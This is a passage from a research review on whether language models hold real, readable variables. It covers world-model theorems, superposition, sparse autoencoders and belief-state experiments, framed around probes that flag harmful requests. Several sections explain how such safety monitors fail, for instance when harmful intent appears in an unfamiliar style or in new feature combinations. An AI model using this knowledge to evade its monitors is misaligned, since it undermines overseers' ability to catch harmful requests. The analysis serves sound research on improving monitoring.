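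### The good regulator theorem

Other theorems conclude that success requires a model of the world. The oldest is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), which people still cite for the claim in its title. It concerns a regulator that responds to the state of a system, as a control tower responds to the positions of aircraft. The state and the response together determine an outcome, and an optimal regulator makes the entropy of that outcome, a measure of how much it varies, as low as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

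To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator's responses in any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator uses only one response per state.

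Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only that the response is a function of the state. An alarm that never goes off meets this definition, because it responds to every request in the same way. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection. Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, because they vary their response to the same state for no benefit.

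The theorem's assumptions seldom fit neural networks either. It assumes that the regulator has direct access to the state, whereas a language model has only text. It also assumes that the frequencies of the states stay constant, or nearly so. It defines success as constancy, so a heating system that kept a room at exactly 45 degrees would count as optimal. And it applies only to the simplest solution, which training doesn't guarantee. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) concludes that the theorem doesn't seem immediately useful or relevant to neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

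Two revisions of the good regulator theorem change what it shows. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) count any system as a good regulator if, from some starting points, it stays within acceptable states indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. The result applies to almost every system, but it gives an engineer nothing to rely on, because the beliefs may be trivial and a different observer might attribute different ones.

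*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an essay on the original proof, adds conditions that force a system to store a model. The system receives information in two rounds and stores only as much from the first as it needs to make optimal decisions after the second. The second round can present enough different problems that any two different states of knowledge would call for different decisions on at least one of them. Under these conditions, the memory must be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the state of the world, given the first round of information.

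The last condition separates kinds of monitor. A company that has settled on one threshold for harm needs to store one bit per request, flagged or not. If it might change the costs later, it needs p. If investigators might later ask any question, such as who the target was or whether the model knew it was helping an attacker, p does not help them. Composites suit the first two cases, but the third needs something much closer to a set of real features. Even then, the theorem determines only what information the memory must hold, not how it is encoded.

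### What capable agents must know

More recent theorems start from an agent's competence. An agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible performance. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent with low regret across a large set of distribution shifts, or changes to its environment, must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. If the agent is optimal, the model is exact. Of the theorems here, this one comes closest to the denotation claim because it shows that robustness alone implies knowledge of real causes, but it requires a much wider range of shifts than most monitors face.

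Richens, Abel and colleagues varied the goals instead of the environment. In their setting, an agent moves between a finite number of states, always sees which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. The goals consist of up to n steps, and for each goal the agent's success rate must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

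√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.075 at a depth of 101 steps and 0.024 at 1,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent can aim either for the door to open at most k times in ten pushes or for it to open more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. An optimal agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards. This switch shows that the door's probability of opening is about 0.7, though the agent never states a probability.

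In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which fell with n at about the predicted rate.

The same paper proves that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. The choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, reveal nothing about P. An alarm that judges each request separately resembles this agent, so the paper gives no reason to think that a monitor must contain a world model. If the theorem applies to monitoring, it applies to the model being monitored rather than to the monitor.

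Richens and colleagues say they show that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. In terms of the three senses of "real", the probabilities are real in the world, but whether they are real in the model remains open. The experimenter also supplies the list of states when setting the goals, so their theorem doesn't show that the network has a variable for each state.

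Li and colleagues use a different criterion. They note that a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They say a network contains a world model if a simple function, usually linear, maps its activations to a simplified description of the world. They count the model as learned only if no equally simple function gets the same description directly from the input. The second condition is a useful check on monitors. If a linear probe for malware requests does no better on activations than on counts of the words in the request, we learn very little about the network from the probe's success.

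In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that real agents are never competent at everything. They prove that if an agent picks its action from the current state alone and is less than optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very long one, on which it breaks the requirement. Their alternative certifies one transition at a time, which allows for an agent that succeeds while being completely wrong about parts of the world that its tasks never involve. This conflicts less with Richens and colleagues' result than it seems to, because they had noted that their proof uses only n of the possible goals. Lu and colleagues' error bound is tighter for short goals, about 0.037 against 0.075 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100. But part of it doesn't shrink as the goals get longer, so the older bound is tighter at n = 1,000. Their procedure also takes the true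 P as an input, so it can check what an agent knows about an environment we already understand, but we can't use it to learn about an unfamiliar one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. The goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world, as in the extreme case where every state looks the same.

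Language models are closer to this second case. Their initial training rewards predicting text, and later training mostly rewards responses that look good to a rater. Both goals are about observations, so the theorems don't guarantee that a model has a variable for whether a user means harm, except to the extent that the variable helps it predict or produce text.

### Variables that the data cannot tell apart

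Even if a network must carry some information, the evidence may not settle which variables carry it. Joshi and colleagues show why with an autoencoder, whose encoder r turns an activation h into coefficients and whose decoder q rebuilds h from them. Take any reversible transformation a. Undoing it after the encoder and applying it before the decoder changes every coefficient, but the reconstruction stays exactly the same, because a and its inverse cancel:

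q(r(h)) = q(a(a⁻¹(r(h))))

Reconstruction error can't distinguish the two versions, however much data we collect. If the first has coefficients for "malware" and "urgent", the second could have their sum and difference instead.

SAEs avoid much of this ambiguity through the sparsity penalty. A request that involves malware but isn't urgent needs one non-zero coefficient if the features are malware and urgency, and two if they are the sum and difference, so the penalty favours the first pair. But if every malware request in the data is also urgent, the difference is always zero for these requests, so the sum alone describes them and the penalty favours the mixture. Joshi and colleagues conclude that sparsity is useful but doesn't guarantee that an analysis has found the underlying variables.

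The table shows how much of this ambiguity each task can tolerate on their account.

| Task | Ambiguity that does no harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification, such as an alarm | Any affine map of all the variables | An analysis returns the sum and difference of "malware" and "urgent" |
| Steering | Mixing within a group of related variables | Two variables that both promote refusal are blended with each other, but not with "written in French" |
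| Knowledge editing | Reordering and rescaling only | The variable for one fact has the wrong sign or size |

An affine map multiplies the variables by a matrix and adds a constant. If the true variables are h and an analysis returns h′ = Ah + b, where A is invertible, then a linear alarm that fires when w·h > t can be replaced by one that fires when w′·h′ > t + w′·b, where w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw. The two alarms agree on every request. Mixing variables matters more for steering, because pushing along a direction that mixes refusal with French would also change the language of the answer.

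Joshi and colleagues offer the table as a starting point for research and list the weakest conditions for reliable steering and editing as open questions. The entry for classification follows from the algebra, but the algebra shows only that a good linear alarm exists on the remixed variables. Training may produce a different one. The algebra also requires A to be invertible, which is impossible when a network packs more features into an activation than the activation has dimensions.

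### When two factors stop agreeing

Let "intent" be 1 if the user wants to do harm and 0 otherwise. Let "format" be 1 if the request has the long, polite style of the company's testers and 0 otherwise. Suppose the monitor's score is

s = intent + format

In the training data, the testers wrote all the harmful prompts and nobody else wrote in their style, so harmfulness and the testers' style always occur together. Harmful prompts score 2, harmless ones score 0, and an alarm that triggers at s > 1 makes no errors.

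In use, harm and style don't always occur together. A harmful request in an ordinary style scores 1 + 0 = 1, and a polite, long-winded harmless one scores 0 + 1 = 1, so no threshold can separate them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, all in an ordinary style, and a tenth of the harmless ones resemble the testers' prompts in style. If the monitor flags only scores above 1, it misses all 100 harmful requests. If it flags scores above 0.5, it catches them but also flags 9,990 harmless ones.

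A probe that used intent alone, format alone, or any other mixture with positive weights would have fitted the training data equally well. Ordinary training produces the equal mixture if the weights start at zero and the two factors have the same scale, because each weight then receives the same adjustment at every step. Nothing in the fitted probe or its training accuracy would reveal the problem.

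Adding examples of the two missing combinations rules out the equal mixture, but it doesn't force the probe to isolate intent. The score 2·intent + format gives 0 and 1 to the two harmless combinations and 2 and 3 to the two harmful ones, so a threshold of 1.5 classifies all four correctly. This score is still a composite that denotes nothing in particular. It would fail only if format could take larger values, such as 3 for an extremely long and polite request. Widening the range of cases rules out more mixtures, as in value equivalence, and a score that works for every possible value of format can't depend on format.

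Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define a property that fits this requirement, content–style separation. Part of a representation has it if intervening on the irrelevant factors leaves that part unchanged as long as the relevant factors stay fixed. Each variable within that part can mix several relevant factors, so a score that blends intent to harm, technical detail and the vulnerability of the target would qualify, provided that style doesn't influence it. Content–style separation is weaker than the denotation claim, since it allows mixtures, but stronger than accurate prediction on the training data, which the equal mixture also achieved. To test for it, an engineer has to name the irrelevant factors and vary them.

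### Three features in two dimensions

The second gap comes from superposition. Let an activation have only two numbers, x and y, and let the network pack three features into it, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength, which is never negative. Suppose the monitor has to detect feature 1, and the training data contain only one active feature at a time, at strength 1. Then x is 1 when feature 1 is active and −0.5 when any other feature is, so the linear rule x > 0.25 detects feature 1 perfectly in these data.

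Now let feature 1 occur at strength 1 together with one of the others at strength 3:

w₁ + 3w₂ = (−0.5, 2.598)

w₁ + 3w₃ = (−0.5, −2.598)

The rule misses both, because x is −0.5, exactly as it is for w₂ or w₃ alone. Retraining the linear probe on these cases wouldn't help. The two mixtures have their midpoint at (−0.5, 0), and so do w₂ and w₃. A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so a probe that classified all four cases correctly would have to score (−0.5, 0) both above and below its threshold. So no line separates the cases with feature 1 from the cases without it.

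The activation still contains this information. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. For example, the activation (−0.5, 2.598) could come from strengths of 1, 3 and 0, or of 2, 4 and 1. Among the combinations without negative strengths, the correct one, 1, 3 and 0, has the fewest active features. For w₂ alone, the same procedure gives 0, 1 and 0, which correctly shows that feature 1 is absent.

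The decoder needs the ban on negative strengths. Without it, the strengths 0, 2 and −1 would also fit the first activation, with the same number of active features but a smaller total size. The usual sparsity penalty would then favor them, and the decoder would miss feature 1. The decoder also needs the true directions, and it fails if all three features are active at once. At equal strengths they cancel to (0, 0), the same activation the network produces when no feature is active.

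*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a network can represent a concept linearly without making it readable by a linear probe. This is a limit on linear probes, not on composites in general. In this example, x + |y|/1.732 equals the strength of feature 1 in all five cases, and a small non-linear probe could learn that expression without identifying features 2 and 3. But it would have to see mixtures during training, because x > 0.25 is already perfect on activations with one feature each, so training on those alone wouldn't favour a more complicated rule. A decoder with the true dictionary handles new combinations without training on them, because how features combine is built into it. Here, knowing the real features gives an advantage under distribution shift that accurate prediction on familiar data doesn't. Whether SAEs learn dictionaries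 accurate enough to provide this advantage has to be tested experimentally.

### How many dimensions linear reading needs

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements, gives an idea of how often superposition should defeat linear probes. Suppose a network has N possible concepts and at most k are active at once. A decoder can recover the active ones if no combination of 2k or fewer concepts cancels out, since two different sets of active concepts then never produce the same activation. In the plane, three features cancel, so this guarantee covers only one active feature, and for two the decoder has to rely on the absence of negative strengths. With many random directions, dangerous cancellations are very unlikely once the number of dimensions reaches roughly

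k·ln(N/k)

For a linear readout that tolerates a small error, Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a lower bound that grows as

(k²/ln k)·ln(N/k)

With a million concepts and 100 active at once, the first formula gives about 920 dimensions for non-linear recovery, and the second gives about 20,000 for linear recovery. Barin-Pacela and colleagues take 4,096 dimensions as a typical activation size, which is well above the first figure but only about a fifth of the second.

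These figures are rough. Both formulas leave out constant factors, which the calculation sets to 1, and nobody knows how many concepts a language model has or how many are active at a time. With 20 active concepts instead of 100, the linear figure falls to about 1,450, which fits easily. The figures also assume that all million concepts must be readable. A harm alarm needs to read only one or two, and training may have kept their directions clear of interference from the rest. A linear probe could then work well in a network far too small for the general guarantee.

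## Experiments in which the true variables are known

Researchers do not have a list of the variables inside an ordinary language model, so they cannot check a direction against the variable it supposedly represents. Some researchers instead choose the hidden variables themselves and generate activations or text from them. They then measure how well a method recovers those variables and how well it performs a task such as raising an alarm. A method that does well on one measure does not always do well on the other.

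### An alarm that meets new combinations

In the most direct test, Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations without a language model. Each example starts with a list of, say, 100 hidden factors, of which at most ten are usually active. Each active factor has a random strength between 0 and 1. A random matrix then mixes the factors into an activation with fewer numbers than factors, such as 47 numbers for 100 factors. The alarm should go off when factor 1 is stronger than 0.5.

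Whenever factor 1 is active in the training data, the other active factors come from the first half of the list. In the test data, factor 1 appears only with factors from the second half, which also occur in training but never with factor 1. Similarly, every malware request in a company's training data might ask for Python code, and attackers might then ask for malware in verse, a form the company had seen only in harmless requests.

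The three-feature example from the previous section, with the first direction made twice as long as the others, shows what goes wrong with a linear probe. Suppose the training data contain factors 1 and 2 together, and factors 2 and 3 together. If s₁ and s₃ are the strengths of factors 1 and 3, a probe that fits these data perfectly can use the rule

s₁ − ½·s₃ > ½

Factors 1 and 3 never occur together in training, so the subtraction does no harm there. When they do occur together, the subtraction lowers the score, and the alarm misses half of the dangerous cases. The alarm raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is still 75%. The score is a composite that denotes nothing, yet it predicts perfectly on data like the training data.

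Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes with two ways of recovering the factors, SAEs and per-input sparse coding. An SAE's encoder computes all the coefficients in one pass, with weights it learned from the training data. Per-input sparse coding searches for each activation's coefficients separately, using a given dictionary and nearly the same loss as an SAE. It starts with every coefficient at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error and sets the small ones back to zero. Because the search starts afresh for each activation, it doesn't depend on which combinations of factors occurred in training, although a learned dictionary might.

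When the researchers supplied the true dictionary, sparse coding classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, whether there were 50 factors or 10,000. This shows that the activations contain the necessary information and that the true dictionary is enough to extract it. But developers of monitors don't have the true dictionary. When the dictionary was learned instead, sparse coding was still more accurate than the linear probe with up to 500 factors (92% versus 83%), but it was less accurate in larger problems. Classifiers built on SAE coefficients had no consistent advantage over classifiers on the raw activations at any size.

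Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured recovery by matching each true factor with a coefficient and averaging the correlations, so 1 means perfect recovery. With 10,000 factors, the linear probe scored only 0.07, yet its readout for factor 1 still had an AUROC of about 0.93 on new combinations. They see this as a case where a good score on one task hides a failure to recover the variables. A company that needs only one alarm could reasonably see it as support for the prediction claim, since the readout ranks cases well even though the probe doesn't recover most of the factors. The comparison with SAEs and sparse coding favours the probe, because only the probe had labels for the factors.

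### Why the learned dictionaries fall short

An SAE could fail this test because its encoder picks the wrong coefficients or because its dictionary contains the wrong directions. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the per-input search. Recovery hardly changed, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for sparse coding that learned its own dictionary. They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck, because a better search can't make up for wrong directions.

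With 100 factors, the directions that sparse coding learned had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Most SAEs did worse, but the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, reached 0.93. With 5,000 factors, every method failed, with similarities of roughly 0.2 to 0.35. One type of SAE there activated about 120 dictionary entries per example, although only ten factors were active, and on average about one of the 120 was correct.

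More data helped sparse coding but not SAEs. With 100 factors, sparse coding's recovery rose from about 0.5 on 100 training examples to 0.98 on 1,000. With 1,000 examples, its accuracy on new combinations was 88%, compared with 68% for the linear probe. Two types of SAE levelled off at a recovery of 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and a third got worse.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a similar failure with planted features that systematically occur together. None of 200 SAEs recovered the full set of true features, although they reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. The typical learned direction had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true one, and the SAEs used about ten times as many active coefficients as the true description needs. The 200 runs covered only ten of the 165 planned settings,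 so SAEs may do better in the others. Still, low reconstruction error is poor evidence that an SAE has found real features.

In these experiments, real features protect an alarm against new combinations of factors, as the denotation claim predicts. But this requires a nearly correct dictionary, which current methods learn only when there are few factors. With a bad dictionary, a developer does no better than with a linear probe.

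### The same methods on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried their methods on two real models, Pythia-70M (a small research model) and Gemma-2-2B (an open model from Google). The true features in these models are unknown, so the researchers could measure only usefulness. They trained simple classifiers on eight datasets to sort texts such as news stories, product reviews and short biographies.

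| Classifier uses | Pythia-70M accuracy | Gemma-2-2B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations (linear probe) | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE coefficients | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding did better than the SAE on all eight datasets and better than the probe on six, but the differences from the probe are tiny. On Pythia-70M, the advantage is about 14 of the 8,000 test texts, which is a weak reason to run a slow search on every activation.

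The training and test texts were also of the same kind. In the synthetic experiments, true features mattered when the combinations were new, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts. So the language-model results show that sparse coding runs at this scale and does slightly better on familiar data, but they don't test its main advantage.

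### Beliefs that training does not ask for

Other researchers put the known variables in the process that generates the text, then train a network on that text and look for those variables inside the network. This process is usually a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move.

For example, suppose a machine with three states repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit. A reader sees the digits but not the state. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the machine must be about to emit its random digit, because a random 0 would have been followed by another 0. If the first two are 1 and 0, the machine is equally likely to be about to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. In both cases, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a one in four chance of being 0 in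 the second. The reader's probabilities for the three states are called a belief state. An ideal reader needs to distinguish these two belief states even though they give the same prediction for the next digit.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, only to predict the next token of such processes. For one process with three states, the correct belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64-number activations reproduced this fractal, which appeared gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, a linear map fitted to the shuffled data sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

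In that process, knowing the belief state is equivalent to knowing the probabilities of the next token, so any network that predicts well has to compute the same information. A second process provides stronger evidence because many of its 36 belief states predict the same next token. It emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network was trained only to predict the next token, yet it kept distinctions that matter only for later tokens. The researchers could recover these distinctions from the activations of all layers together but not from the final layer, so a monitor that read only the final layer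 would have missed them.

These belief states denote something definite, because Bayes' rule gives the correct belief after every sequence and the network's version can be checked against it for errors. A belief state tracks what the text reveals about the process rather than the hidden state itself, but no monitor that reads text could track more than that.

A monitor also needs to read one variable without picking up others. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes into a single stream of tokens without marking which part came from which process. Each process has three states, so tracking every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations,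 and the five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces.

The researchers then added noise that made the five beliefs depend on one another, so tracking them separately lost some accuracy. The networks still represented the beliefs separately early in training and used more dimensions only later. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find readable variables in a network, but it also means that such variables can be simplifications that leave out real connections between the things they track.

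Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the result to pairs of processes that respond to each other's outputs, like two agents in conversation. The network again kept a separate belief about each one. When the researchers replaced its belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. The belief was therefore real in the model as well as in the world, in the sense used earlier. But such edits didn't work for every process they tried. They also found that merging tokens, which gives the network a coarser record of what the agents did, can destroy the separation between the two beliefs.

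### Acting on an estimate

When the exact beliefs are known, researchers can also measure how much harm an inaccurate estimate does. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, trained a small transformer on tokens from two independent hidden processes. He wanted to control the belief about one process, the target, and leave the belief about the other alone. At each step, an estimator supplied a value for the target belief, a controller compared it with the desired value, and the program pushed the network's activation along a fixed direction to reduce the difference.

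Erramilli compared ten estimators and kept everything else the same. They included the exact belief, a linear probe, deliberately noisy or coarse versions, and one that used only the latest token. Worse estimates generally led to worse control. The Spearman rank correlation between the two errors was 0.95, where 1 would mean that both ranked the ten estimators in the same order. Because the experiment used a single small network and errors that the researcher introduced himself, the result is mainly a check that accuracy matters at all once something acts on the estimate.

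In one exception, the linear probe sometimes controlled the network slightly better than the exact belief did. Erramilli's explanation is that the controller changes the state inside the transformer, and the probe may match that state more closely than the correct belief about the outside process does. If so, matching the transformer's state helped control slightly more than being right about the outside process.

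In a second test, he deliberately used a composite. The estimator returned the target belief plus half of the unwanted one, and the program pushed along a direction mixed in the same way. The error in the target fell from 25.02 without control to 4.81, not far from the 3.56 achieved with the exact belief and an unmixed direction. But movement in the unwanted variable rose from 0.037 to 0.079, which someone who measured only the target would have missed. The test changed both the estimate and the direction of the push, so it can't show which caused the side effect. An alarm that only reads activations has no such side effects, but a system that uses the alarm's score to decide how to change the activations may have them.

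In one case from the same paper, every available variable was real, but a weighted sum of them still failed. Erramilli used Tracr, which compiles a written program into a transformer and provides the name of every variable. The program detects an A followed by a B. A weighted sum of the variables for the previous and current tokens explained only about half of the variation in the detector. Adding the product of "the previous token is A" and "the current token is B" explained all of it. A weighted sum was also enough when the analyst's list included the finished detector. A developer with a dictionary of true features might similarly find that no single feature or weighted sum of features captures what the alarm is meant to detect.

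### From planted processes to language models

All these experiments use data that contain the variables by construction. They can show that a network finds such variables when they exist and that having them helps, but not that harmful intent, say, is such a variable in ordinary text, or that a language model has a variable for it. Several recent studies try to address this limitation.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open language models that had not been trained on the task. They filled the prompts with 20,000 letters generated by a hidden process, and did this for 40 processes, 30 of them designed for the study. A linear map recovered the correct belief states from the models' activations, with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers changed the activations at the last ten positions to match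 a different belief, the models' predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect.

They are cautious about this result. Activations from much simpler sequences, in which each letter depended at most on the one before, also gave surprisingly high R² values for most kinds of process, so part of the score comes from something more general than the belief state. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. The belief might also be readable only because the model represents some other feature related to it. Even on the most favourable reading, the study shows that a model can track a hidden state when thousands of tokens are devoted to it, whereas a user's intent usually has to be inferred from a few sentences.

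Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a known variable in ordinary-looking prose. Gemma-2-2B wrote documents while a program steered it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on 400,000 of these documents. Because he knew the switching rule and could run the steered model, he could calculate the correct probability that each direction was active at each token.

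The new model only partly tracked the variable. A linear map recovered the belief with an R² of 0.49 and picked the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal calculation and 12.5% for guessing. A second model, trained on text where the direction could switch to any of the other seven, still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the score came from recognising the current direction in the wording, and a smaller part came from having learned the order in which directions follow one another. Jerpelea did not test whether changing the belief inside the model changes what it writes, so whether the variable is real in the model remains open.

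The evidence is weaker still for a model trained on natural text, where no variables were planted. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of SAE features arranged like belief states and found 13 candidates. Because a group can have the right shape by accident, the paper tested whether a position within the shape predicts anything that the individual features don't. Three candidates passed for positions near the corners of the shape, where one hidden state would be almost certain, and four passed for positions inside it. The paper presents these results as preliminary evidence. Without a known process to compare the candidates with, nobody can yet say which hidden states they would be beliefs about.

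## Whether features found in language models are stable and better than chance

Researchers don't know the true features behind real activations, so they can't grade an SAE against them as they can with planted variables. They can check whether a trained dictionary beats a partly random one, which is a minimum for any claim that its features are real. They can also check whether a second SAE, trained on the same activations with a different random seed, learns the same entries, as it should if the features are canonical.

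### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on planted features. They built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active entries. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, every type explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the planted features, almost all of them among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs missed the rare features, which matters for monitoring because requests for ransomware are rare.

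TopK did much better when all the features were equally common, recovering 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a similar method that fixes the number of active entries per batch of activations instead of per activation, recovered three of the 3,200 features but still explained about two thirds of the variance.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. In one version, they froze the dictionary's directions. In another, they let each direction move only while its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. In a third, they froze the encoder's weights, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each dictionary entry.

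They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three tests that people often take as evidence of real features. In the interpretability test, one language model describes an entry from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Sparse probing finds the entry that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how well it classifies them. Causal editing changes the coefficients for "Paris" and checks whether the model then places the city in another country while other facts about it stay the same. The best partly random SAE scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the trained one on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

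The best random version was not the same one each time. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one entry | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

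The first two random versions also keep a trained encoder. The encoder determines when each entry activates, and the interpretability and probing scores depend on those activations. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the entries scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5.

A direction kept near its random start can also still partly match a real feature. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a cosine of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying close enough to any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this rules out only close matches. Partial matches probably don't fully explain the results, though, because when they raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing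 score from 0.73 to 0.68.

Training does help. Across two models and three seeds per setting, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. If a partly random dictionary scores within a few points of a trained one on a test, doing well on that test can't show that any particular dictionary entry is a real feature.

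### Networks that have learned nothing

A high interpretability score may also come from the text rather than the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of matching size. On the largest model, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained one. The scores differed more on the smallest models. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word's usual input vector, the scores fell to near chance, so the test does not give everything a high score.

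A network with random weights still represents a given word with the same input vector every time. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for the word "malware" from such a network, and anyone can describe that feature correctly. The feature corresponds to something real, the presence of the word in the text, but it gives no information about what a network learns in training.

One measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Entries in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues treat this only as a hint of how abstract an entry is. But a monitor that detects requests for help with an attack needs entries that respond to a wider range of tokens, because no single word marks such requests.

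### Whether the scores can tell dictionaries apart

If partly random SAEs score almost as well as trained ones, the tests may be too imprecise to tell them apart. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six tests from SAEBench, the standard suite. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and checked scores from three of the tests against the true quality of SAEs trained on planted features. The planted features came from SynthSAEBench (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark designed to resemble language models, with correlated features and features that occur only when a broader one does.

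Two of the six tests, which delete the entries most closely linked to a concept and measure the effect on a classifier, failed badly. With 500 entries deleted, the scores on both fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. At its usual setting, one of them ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. However, probing can miss differences between SAEs. On planted features, classifiers that used 16 entries reached over 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

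Chanin's noise estimates help in interpreting the random baselines. For one-entry sparse probing with five datasets, he found that a difference of less than 0.035 between two single runs is unreliable, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 could be noise. For interpretability the threshold was 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real, though small. This comparison is rough because Chanin used a different SAE for the same layer of the same model, and Korznikov and colleagues averaged their probing scores over three seeds.

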